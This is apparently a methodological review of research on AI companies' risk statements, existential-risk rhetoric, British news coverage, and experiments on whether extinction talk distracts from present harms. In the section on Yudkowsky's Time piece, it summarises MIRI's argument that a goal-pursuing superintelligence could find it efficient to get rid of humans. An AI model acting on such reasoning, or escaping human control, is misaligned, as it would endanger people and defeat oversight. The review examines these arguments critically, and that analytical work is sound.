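The choice of texts pushed the result in the same direction. Molina Avila found the interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks" and kept only the parts of the hearing that fitted the theme. Two of the five web pages introduce OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and on forecasting emerging risks, and pages on those subjects are bound to discuss the future. A fairer sample would have included OpenAI's pages on subjects such as child safety. These eight texts can't test the claim that extinction talk distracts regulators from present harms, because it is a claim about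 effects.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in annual reports, codes statements by how specific they are. A statement is boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in any company's report, and moderately specific if it names a kind of risk but gives no concrete response. This is a better kind of code because a coder can apply it without deciding how dangerous AI is.

It also works on the statements that De and colleagues quote. OpenAI's remark that its tools, "like any technology", come with real risks is close to boilerplate. Anthropic's statement that it tests whether its models could help non-experts create chemical or biological threats is more specific and gives outsiders something to ask about.

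None of the four studies compares AI companies with companies in general, but *Unmitigated?* (2026) provides a baseline by reviewing what the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge about AI risks. An estimated 62% acknowledged no AI risks, compared with 32% of the largest 100. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, so their willingness to discuss danger is unusual. This may be because they know more about the risks than other companies do, gain more from discussing them, or face more questions.

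### Whose words are in the corpus

All four studies discuss company discourse, but De and colleagues use only texts that the companies wrote, while the other three collections also include the words of outsiders.

| Study | Whose words it contains | What the selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | Staff of three companies, on official websites | Pages that rank high in a search for safety words |
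| Wilfley and colleagues | OpenAI staff, plus outside co-authors of 13 of the 30 publications | Everything in two sections of the website, but only publications that mention ethics |
| Molina Avila | Altman, his colleagues, senators and interviewers | Talk about risk |
| Nieborg and colleagues | OpenAI staff, journalists, podcast hosts and parties to lawsuits | Prominent texts about OpenAI and its leaders |

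Nieborg and colleagues have the most varied corpus, which includes magazine articles, podcasts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, patents and lawsuits. They don't report how many of each. These texts are produced in very different ways. A journalist chooses which of Altman's sentences to print, an opponent in a lawsuit tries to make the company look bad, and someone whose email leaked never expected the public to read it.

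Much of this appears in the findings as "OpenAI's discourse". For example, Nieborg and colleagues write that OpenAI began with a commitment "to save the world from a dystopian future", and cite a *Vanity Fair* article from 2015. A reader has to look up the article to find out whether Altman or the journalist chose those words. Similarly, Molina Avila's first example of how OpenAI makes responsibility collective is a remark by a senator, who was impressed that companies were asking the government to stop them.

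Nieborg and colleagues want to describe OpenAI's strategy, so they need to separate what the company said from what others said about it. A researcher can do this by recording who chose the words in each passage, for which audience, and whether they meant to publish them. A mixed corpus is suitable for studying the conversation around OpenAI, because journalists and critics may have done as much as Altman to make AGI sound inevitable, and only a corpus that includes them could show this.

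Nieborg and colleagues also go too far in their reading of one passage that clearly is OpenAI's. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Their reasons included falling costs and a growing number of developers. Nieborg and colleagues reply that nobody can know every possible course of action, so nobody can know that AI is inevitable. That is a good reply to a claim of strict inevitability, but Altman and his colleagues were arguing that AI would be very hard to stop. A reply to that argument needs to address the costs and the number of developers.

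Researchers can also build a corpus around an event. Stanusch and Rogers (2026) chose the period around Altman's firing and rehiring at OpenAI for *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*. When people in the industry are reacting to the same event, their statements are easier to compare.

### What public documents show about conduct

Public documents are good evidence of what a company promised, when, and to whom, and they can also show how it is organised. De and colleagues list the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and treat the eminent names as a way of building authority. But the list also shows that Altman, the chief executive, was one of four board members on a committee that advised on the safety of his own company's work. The announcement can't show whether the committee ever stopped anything.

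De and colleagues acknowledge that the documents they studied mainly show how companies communicate and may not reflect what happens inside the companies. Yet they write in their discussion that the companies' statements "illuminate gaps between stated commitments and operational practices". Finding such gaps would also require evidence of the companies' practices, and they have only the statements.

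In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) come a little closer to measuring what companies do. They divided eight commitments made by 16 companies into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company tests its models with outside experts. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked about. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

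These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. Some of them may have poor security, but a company with good security also has a reason not to describe it. OpenAI's high score also reflects only what it disclosed, so it doesn't refute the charge of ethics washing.

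To establish how a company behaves, a researcher would have to add evidence that the company doesn't control, or at least didn't write for the public:

- dated records of decisions to release, delay or cancel a model, with the test results that managers had in front of them
- budgets, staff numbers and computing power for safety work, compared with those for products
- interviews with current and former employees, including people who lost internal arguments
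- audits by outsiders with access to models and internal files
- lobbying records, to compare with public positions on the same laws

Some new laws should make this easier. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI, lists requirements to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to protect whistleblowers. Legally required incident reports would be much better evidence than blog posts, if researchers can see them.

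### Telling sincere from strategic speech

Suppose the people who run an AI company sincerely think their technology could cause a catastrophe, but expect others to build it if they don't. They would probably warn the public, describe their tests, and admit that safety work is never finished because each new model can do new things. They would ask governments for rules and worry that bad rules would discredit good ones. They might well argue that they have to stay at the frontier to have any influence.

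This closely matches what De and colleagues found. It is also what a company might write if it cared only about its reputation and wanted light regulation. Pérez-Urbina faces the same difficulty when calling it "particularly insidious" to acknowledge a risk and then propose a technical solution.

A short calculation shows how little such statements reveal about motives:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sincere / chance if strategic)

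Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a company is sincere or strategic, and thinks that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of strategic ones would publish a warning. A warning then multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1.125, raising its probability from 50% to only 53%. But if the company instead does something expensive that 60% of sincere companies and 20% of strategic ones would do, the odds triple and the probability rises to 75%. These percentages are invented, but evidence is more useful when the two sorts of company would produce it at very different rates.

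A company can also believe in a risk and still choose its words to please investors, and its employees may not all believe the same things. In practice, it matters most whether the company would keep making a claim, and acting on it, if doing so lost it money. Even knowing that wouldn't show whether the danger is real, since people can be right or wrong about a risk whether or not they are sincere.

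Anthropic's changing position on regulation is a useful test case. In 2024 it asked mainly for transparency and flexible incentives. By June 2026 it wanted much stronger powers for governments and compulsory independent evaluations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei said the company had focused on lighter measures because they "felt like all that was possible", and that the evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable. A sceptic could answer that strict rules suit a company once it is large enough to meet them more easily than its smaller rivals.

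Both accounts fit the published statements, but internal documents from 2024 could help distinguish between them. If Amodei is right, the documents should show that staff discussed stronger rules and dropped them as unrealistic. If the sceptic is right, they should show that the company preferred light rules and changed its mind when its market position changed.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is somewhat better evidence than a statement, because the law sets financial penalties for companies that break their own published commitments. But Anthropic itself points out that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already follow, so it probably gave up little by supporting the law. A company would give stronger evidence by backing a rule that stopped it from doing something profitable and left its competitors freer.

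| What to observe | Likely if the company is sincere | Likely if the speech is only strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages whose authors didn't expect publication | The same fears as in public | No such fears, or discussion of how useful they are |
| Statements to regulators, customers and investors in the same months | Much the same risks, in different words | Risks that grow or shrink with the audience |
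| A safety promise that becomes expensive | The company keeps it, or argues openly for changing it first | The company drops or reinterprets it quietly |
| A proposed law that would cost the company more than its rivals | Support at least some of the time | Consistent opposition |

None of these observations is decisive. For example, companies have legal reasons to list many risks for investors, and a sincere company may break an expensive promise because it fears a less careful competitor will overtake it. Several of these observations together would still be much stronger evidence than a close reading of a blog post.

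Two of the studies had some of this material but didn't use it for this purpose. Nieborg and colleagues had leaked emails and court documents but didn't compare them with OpenAI's public statements from the same time. Molina Avila chose a hearing, interviews and web pages because they address different audiences, but decided not to compare them systematically.

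## Reading existential-risk writing and its news coverage

Many people who warn that AI could cause human extinction have no AI product to sell, so commercial interest explains their warnings less easily than it explains a company's. Some researchers trace the appeal of these warnings to science fiction, religion and the standing of the people who give them. These studies of rhetoric are better at showing whose warnings get attention than at showing what would have to be true for the warnings to be right. Studies that reconstruct the reasoning to find out where optimists and pessimists disagree are better suited to the second question.

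### Asking critics the same questions

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps in the debate, using one text for each. They ask what future each author wants, who would win and lose in it, what part science plays, and how much choice people have. They report that all three camps present AI's future as inevitable.

| Camp and text | What the authors want | What Oldenburg and Papyshev say they treat as inevitable |
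|---|---|---|
| Existential-risk proponents: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2025 | An international halt to superintelligent AI, or strict limits on it | Human disempowerment or extinction, unless governments act |
| Accelerationists, who want faster development: "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", by Marc Andreessen, 2023 | Growth through technology and free markets | Prosperity, unless regulators get in the way |
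| Critical AI scholars: the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), 2022 | Technology that serves marginalised communities, and the freedom not to build it | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist |

Most studies of this kind examine only people the analyst distrusts. If a researcher looks for talk of inevitability only in warnings about extinction, readers can't tell whether such talk is peculiar to those warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev find it in all three camps, so its presence is no reason to distrust existential-risk writers in particular. Asking the same questions about every camp also tests the categories behind those questions, since a category that fits every text may be too broad.

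This claim is too broad. Every entry in the last column of the table contains the word "unless", and Oldenburg and Papyshev say that the future is inevitable in these texts if "left unchecked". A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", yet MIRI asks for a global "off switch" for AI development, which would be pointless if extinction were certain. Andreessen argues that technology and markets are the only way to prosperity, which doesn't imply that prosperity is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev write early in their results that DAIR does not imagine AI as inevitable, but later write that it does, in its own way.

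Almost anybody who recommends a course of action says that things will go badly without it, which is determinism by Oldenburg and Papyshev's standard. Their own claim that effective governance "requires explicitly rejecting deterministic narratives" is therefore deterministic too.

They also asked how the three groups construct AI's future as inevitable, which assumes that the groups do. Their section on determinism quotes almost nothing from the three texts, so a reader who doubts the finding has to check the originals. They would have told readers more by recording, for each prediction, how likely its author thinks it is, what it depends on and who could change it.

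A single text can show that a position exists and how one author argued for it at one time, but not how common the position is within a camp. MIRI and Sam Altman both count as existential-risk proponents in some sense, but MIRI wants a halt. Altman was running a company that was trying to build AGI when he signed a 2023 statement calling mitigation of the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The three texts also have different purposes. DAIR's explains how an institute conducts research, so it has less reason to make predictions than a text about the end of humanity does. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they offer only a snapshot. Five texts of the same type from each camp would have shown whether views differ more between camps than within them.

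Oldenburg and Papyshev treat the manifestos evenly until they make their recommendations. They want governments to rely on observed outcomes, run pilot programmes and correct their mistakes. This works if the early failures are small enough to learn from, but MIRI argues that there would be no second chance. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention this objection and compare AI with nuclear energy, where regulators learned from accidents, but they concede that catastrophic AI may be different and leave the question open. Their advice therefore depends on how severe early failures would be, which comparing manifestos cannot settle.

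### Extinction in British newspapers

Most people meet these arguments in the news, and not in manifestos. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation, examines how British newspapers covered existential risk in the six months after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. A database search produced 423 articles, of which 196, from 33 newspapers, were relevant. Horváthová then analysed five of them with Fairclough's three stages:

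- a *Daily Mail* feature asking whether AI could destroy humanity
- a news report in *The Independent* on the 2023 extinction statement
- an opinion piece in *The Guardian* arguing that the apocalypse isn't coming
- an article in *The Times* by two Oxford professors on how to contain AI
- an analysis in Scotland's *Herald* of what AI means for Scottish politicians

The most useful finding is that the five articles contain very little about how AI could kill everyone. The journalists usually quote a famous person who is worried and then move on to jobs, disinformation or China. Readers don't learn why that person is worried, so they have little basis for judging whether the fear is reasonable.

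Horváthová goes further and concludes that the British news media present existential risk "in a sensationalised manner". The *Daily Mail* does, with words like "sinister" and "monstrous", but *The Guardian* dismisses the danger, *The Times* ends on an optimistic note, and the *Herald* mentions the risk only briefly. Horváthová kept adding articles until they stopped producing new themes, which is a sensible way to find the range of coverage but can't show which sort of article is typical. Counting headlines is better suited to that. Roe and Perkins, whom Horváthová cites, found that 37% of the UK headlines they studied from the first five months of 2023 presented AI as an impending danger. Horváthová could have done a similar count with all 196 articles, noting whether extinction is the main subject, whom the journalist quotes, and whether the journalist accepts or disputes the claim.

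The five articles rely heavily on men from the technology industry, and most of them treat executives and academics as one group of "experts". Horváthová sees signs of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, but newspaper quotations can't establish that. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, one of the men quoted most often, had recently resigned from Google, so he doesn't clearly represent the industry.

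Horváthová also reports that all five articles mention people or institutions involved in effective altruism but never name the movement. Effective altruism tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and has funded work on AI risk. The finding needs checking because the dissertation describes Altman as a prominent effective altruist, which is doubtful, and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with founding the Future of Life Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which is a different organization.

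In the dissertation, Horváthová treats critics of existential risk more leniently than its proponents. She faults *The Independent* for not questioning the motives of the people who signed the extinction statement, but doesn't ask for evidence when the *Guardian* writer claims that talk of doom is a form of advertising for AI companies. She does disclose her left-wing politics and her opposition to talk of distant dangers, and concedes that agreeing with an article makes it harder to evaluate critically. A second reader who took extinction seriously would have helped correct the uneven treatment.

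### Prophets and shepherds

In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) study the people these journalists quote. They read tweets, books, interviews and press reports much as biblical scholars read scripture, and argue that Altman, Elon Musk, Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others unknowingly follow patterns set by the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. Their best parallel is between Harari, who warns that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness", and Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens and saw that "they had no light". Both describe a catastrophe that people still have a chance to avert.

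Other parallels are much weaker. Lagerkvist and colleagues connect Altman's interview phrase "we'll see in the coming years" with Hebrew words for a prophet that come from the verb "to see". They admit that the phrase may sound commonplace, but reply that what matters is who is speaking. If so, the evidence for Altman's prophetic standing has to come from how audiences treat him, and his choice of words hardly matters. When Harari denies being a prophet, they point out that the prophet Amos denied it too. Barkett treated Amodei's disclaimer the same way, and it is hard to see what Harari or Amodei could have said that would count against the theory.

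Their choice of texts makes this worse. They searched for texts that combined AI with words like "apocalypse" and "end times", then selected those that used the rhetoric they wanted to examine. This is acceptable for exploring an idea, which is all they claim to do. To show that prophecy is characteristic of talk about AI, they would have to compare that talk with forecasts by climate scientists or epidemiologists, who also warn of disasters and say how to avoid them.

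At the end of the article, they consider how biblical writers told true prophets from false ones. One test was whether the predictions came true, and they conclude that we will know AI's true prophets only when that happens. The test can't confirm a prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to apply it. But many forecasts can be checked earlier. In 2022 Altman predicted that experts would be surprised to find language models adding to human knowledge, and AI systems have since produced new mathematics. In February 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than 50, and that it could be two or ten. Two years have now passed, but not five or ten. People can also examine the reasons for a forecast before its date arrives.

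Lagerkvist and colleagues borrow one idea from Foucault, pastoral power, in which a leader gains authority by claiming to look after people as a shepherd looks after a flock. McKelvey and Roberge's *Recursive Power* draws on Foucault much more. Its main concept is governmentality, his term for how institutions, procedures and expert knowledge steer what a population does, mostly without giving orders. For example, nobody orders people to pay their bills early, but many do because lenders will check their credit scores.

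McKelvey and Roberge begin with two statements from October 2014. Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", while Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, predicted cheap and reliable machine intelligence running almost unnoticed behind everything. They argue that these visions support each other. Talk of a demon makes AI seem momentous and creates a need for expert guardians, while Kelly's dull business version spreads AI through offices and hospitals. Both, they say, make AI look like a technical matter rather than a political one.

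Their approach draws attention to who gets consulted about AI, which a study of wording alone could miss. If the main problem with AI is controlling a superintelligence, the few people who understand that problem become the natural people to consult about AI in general. A researcher could investigate this by recording who testified to parliaments about AI each year, what qualified them, and who asked to speak but wasn't invited.

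McKelvey and Roberge don't do this. They define no corpus, and they chose Musk and Kelly as icons. Some of their supporting evidence is also weak. To show that concern for the distant future drives effective altruism's spending, they report that $40 million of the movement's $416 million in 2019 went to risks from AI, while only $2 million went to "other near-term work". But 90% of the money went to things other than AI, and the word "other" suggests that larger near-term categories are missing from the comparison.

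Their political argument has two further problems. First, MIRI later demanded that governments stop the development of superintelligence, which is a plainly political demand. Second, their objection that existential-risk thinkers value vast numbers of future people above today's poor is serious, but it applies only to some arguments for reducing the risk. It doesn't apply to the fear that AI could kill people who are already alive.

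Pérez-Urbina and Horváthová both apply Fairclough's stages to a defined set of texts, whereas McKelvey and Roberge use Foucault without defining a set of texts. Fairclough's stages may appeal to researchers partly because one person can apply them to five articles, while a proper Foucauldian study has to follow institutions over many years. These examples are too few to show how common either approach is. Finding out would require checking the methods of a much larger set of studies, such as the 81 papers that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed.

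### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) study which beliefs lead some people to expect disaster from AI and others not to. Their corpus is the April 2018 to March 2026 run of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and writers.

They used three language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and to break it into conclusions and premises. Two models worked independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types:

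- factual: something is or was the case
- forecast: something will happen
- causal: one thing leads to another
- evaluative: something is good or bad
- definitional: a word means something, or a thing counts as something

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. He argues that control would require extremely complex software to run without faults for a century or more, that superintelligent systems can modify themselves, and that an existential disaster allows no second attempt. Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, thinks the danger is manageable. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he points out that countermeasures have followed past breakthroughs. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and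 whether people could recover from its failures.

Yampolskiy also compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. A rhetorical analyst would probably notice how hopeless this makes control sound. Koçak and colleagues record it as a definitional premise, which makes it easier to ask whether the comparison is a good one. Unlike perpetual motion, controlling a superintelligence would not violate any known law of nature, so Yampolskiy's argument must rest mostly on his other premises.

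Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers and had the models find the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
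| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal beliefs and forecasts therefore account for about two-thirds of the roots. Disputes about jobs follow a similar pattern, with forecasts alone making up nearly half. In disputes about AI companions, values and definitions seem to matter more, but that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

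This result is partly due to the design, since an optimist and a pessimist about extinction already disagree about the future. The guests also tend to talk about science and technology. A debate between MIRI and DAIR might be much more about values, because DAIR's text is largely about who should decide what gets built. Still, Koçak and colleagues cite a project by Rosenberg and colleagues in which opposing experts argued with each other for months and also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, which makes the finding more believable.

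Another difficulty is that about three-quarters of the conclusions rest on at least one unstated premise. The models supplied these premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, which can make an argument look better than it was. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries written by the models, not with the interviews. The models then sorted the disagreements by type as well, and the main result depends on that sorting.

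In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They also conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals (30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part both times). They identify three main debates: whether people design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from massive computing power, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up.

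The first debate is close to what Koçak and colleagues call the central tension over existential risk, which is whether AI is an artefact whose makers can anticipate its behaviour or a process that exceeds their foresight. The two teams found much the same division in very different material, which is encouraging. Evidence about real systems should help to resolve it.

The interviews suggest a more ordinary reason for striking metaphors than the pursuit of power. AI professionals told Anthis and colleagues that they struggle to keep up with new information and to explain AI to coworkers, friends and family. Someone who calls AI an alien or a demon may just be trying to help a relative understand it quickly. But the team recruited people through LinkedIn events, and only one of the three researchers coded the interviews, so interviews with other groups, or coding by other researchers, might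 give different results.

For newspaper articles, their software analysed only the text within two sentences of a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot", so it could count thousands of worried quotations without detecting that the journalist later dismissed them. Horváthová could see such dismissals by reading five articles closely, but could not have read hundreds of thousands that way.

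### One passage, read twice

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine, "We are not ready", and said we were not on track to become much readier in the foreseeable future. He wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", including children who had done nothing wrong. A researcher can read these lines as rhetoric or as an argument.

| Yudkowsky's words | Read as rhetoric | Read as an argument |
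|---|---|---|
| "We are not ready" | "We" spreads responsibility over all of humanity, although a few companies build these systems | Factual premise (P1): nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people |
| Not "on track to be significantly readier" | The repeated "We are not" sounds like a judge reading out a verdict | Forecast (P2): methods of control won't improve enough in time |
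| "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" | "Will" leaves no room for doubt, and "everyone" includes the reader | Causal premise (P3): building such AI while unprepared kills everyone |
| "children who did not choose this" | Innocent victims arouse pity and make disagreement look heartless | Evaluative premise (P4): it is wrong to impose this on people who have no say |

The unstated conclusion is that developers should stop. In a simplified form of the notation that Koçak and colleagues use, where a plus sign joins premises that work together, the argument is:

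P1 + P2 + P3 + P4 ⇒ developers should not go ahead

The argument depends mostly on P3, but these lines give no reason to believe it. MIRI gives reasons in *The Problem*, in passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote. MIRI argues that AI companies are deliberately building systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. For a superintelligence with its own goals, keeping humans around "is unlikely to be the most efficient solution" to its problems, and it would be powerful enough to get rid of humans. LeCun could accept that companies want AI to pursue goals and still reject P3, because he expects AI to improve gradually and other AI systems to help contain the dangerous ones.

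A rhetorical analyst would rightly point out that the word "will" makes Yudkowsky sound completely certain, while someone reconstructing his argument would ask whether it depends on that certainty. If there were only a 10% chance that everyone would die, many people would still want developers to stop, so showing that he overstated his confidence wouldn't refute his conclusion.

The mention of children is a similar case. A rhetorical analyst might treat it as a play for sympathy, and it may well be one. But it is also part of an argument that a few developers are taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it. An analyst who only labels the sentence an emotional appeal will miss this argument.

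Reconstructing the premises also leaves out information. P1 is worded as "nobody knows how to control" such AI, which removes Yudkowsky's "we" and the question of who exactly is going ahead. The reconstruction also omits why *Time* gave him the space. Lagerkvist and colleagues call him "a founding figure in AI development", and a researcher interested in authority would want to know who regards him that way and what he gains from it.

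The *Guardian* article in Horváthová's sample deserves the same treatment. Its author calls discussion of extinction "silly", which invites readers to feel more sensible than the people who are worried. The author argues that warnings of doom are a form of advertising because they bring AI companies credibility and investment, and implies that the danger isn't real. Even if the warnings do bring those benefits, the danger could still be real, just as fire is dangerous even though companies that make fire extinguishers profit from warnings about it.

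## Testing whether the talk has the effects attributed to it

Critics of existential-risk writing often say that it distracts people from the harms AI already does. Researchers who study government strategies often say that official visions lock countries into a path. Both are claims about effects, which a close reading of the texts can't establish. A good experiment found evidence against the distraction claim, but only among members of the public. There is much less evidence on lock-in.

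### Who says that extinction talk distracts

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe, published a strong version of the distraction claim. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to make documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. Tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, whereas AI companies, in this account, point to much larger harms that haven't happened yet.

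The main evidence is a comparison over time. Kayser-Bril writes that official documents, such as a 2016 American one and a 2021 European Commission one, never listed societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning in a speech, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

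The speech does show that the warning reached the top of the Commission. To show that discrimination got less attention there as a result, researchers would have to count how often officials discussed it before and after the warning. ChatGPT's release, which came between the earlier documents and the speech, could also explain both the new fear of extinction and the new wish to be lenient with AI companies.

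Other versions of the claim are more cautious. AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), says that the organisation also takes long-term risks seriously and objects mainly to extreme positions. A 2023 essay in the magazine Noema warned only that extinction talk "could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the argument as being about talent, funding and attention, and takes no position on it. These claims differ, and evidence about the public doesn't settle the claim about regulators.

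### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about the public. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the research-volunteer website Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

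Hoes and Gilardi's experiment had four groups. Three each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

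In the first study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that "capable" mixes up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the second study they instead asked about likelihood within ten years and about impact, and in the third they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
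|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
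| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values need adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

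The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2. This is the best evidence for distraction in the article, and it only just misses significance after the adjustment. It didn't recur in Study 3, which had more participants. The published figures for Study 3 (a change of 0.11 and an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which corresponds to 0.755 standard errors) also give a rough idea of how large an effect the experiment could have missed:

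standard error ≈ 0.11 / 0.755 ≈ 0.146

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± (1.96 × 0.146) ≈ −0.18 to 0.40

A fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans like these. But Study 3 didn't repeat Study 2 exactly. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one statement per category, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them. I wouldn't dismiss the earlier result entirely until someone has repeated Study 2 without these changes.

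A more basic problem is that ratings don't force participants to choose between the two kinds of risk. A participant can give both nine out of ten, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend the same afternoon on facial recognition. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. A stricter test would give participants a fixed budget to divide between the two kinds of risk.

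Five headlines are also very little exposure. By 2024 the participants, including those in the control group, had lived through a year of prominent warnings about extinction, so the experiment measured the effect of a few more headlines on people who had probably seen many already. To study long exposure, a researcher could offer people a free weekly newsletter on AI, randomly assign some of them to an edition that often covers extinction, and survey everyone again after six months.

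In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, which summarises the finding better than the article's title does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the result is evidence against the idea that such discussion simply distracts individuals, but leaves open how it affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

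### What legislators pay attention to

Records of legislative debates don't fit the distraction claim very well either. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. This evidence is inconclusive, since "regulation" could include rules meant to prevent extinction.

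The reports of American state committees on AI are more specific. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, coded all 18 that they could find. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%. None of the reports covered AI that conflicts with human goals or pursues its own, although 48% of the research documents used for comparison did. Since the reports omit the main way in which AI is supposed to cause extinction, concern about extinction can't have displaced much else in them.

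Talk of AI's benefits may have crowded out more discussion of present harms than fear of AI did. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 for how deeply it discussed AI's benefits and risks in each sector. Benefits for government services got 30 of a possible 36 points, and risks got 21. No report mentioned any risks for agriculture. Someone who thinks state legislators neglect present harms might do better to study optimism about AI than fear of it.

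Some present harms do get little attention. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) analyses about 1,000 governance documents, mostly from the American federal government. Security, privacy and transparency are among the subjects covered most often, while environmental harm and the centralisation of power are among those covered least often. Risks from several AI systems interacting, a fairly speculative worry, are also among the least covered, so the neglected subjects aren't all present harms. A language model coded the documents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository warns that it tends to overstate what they cover.

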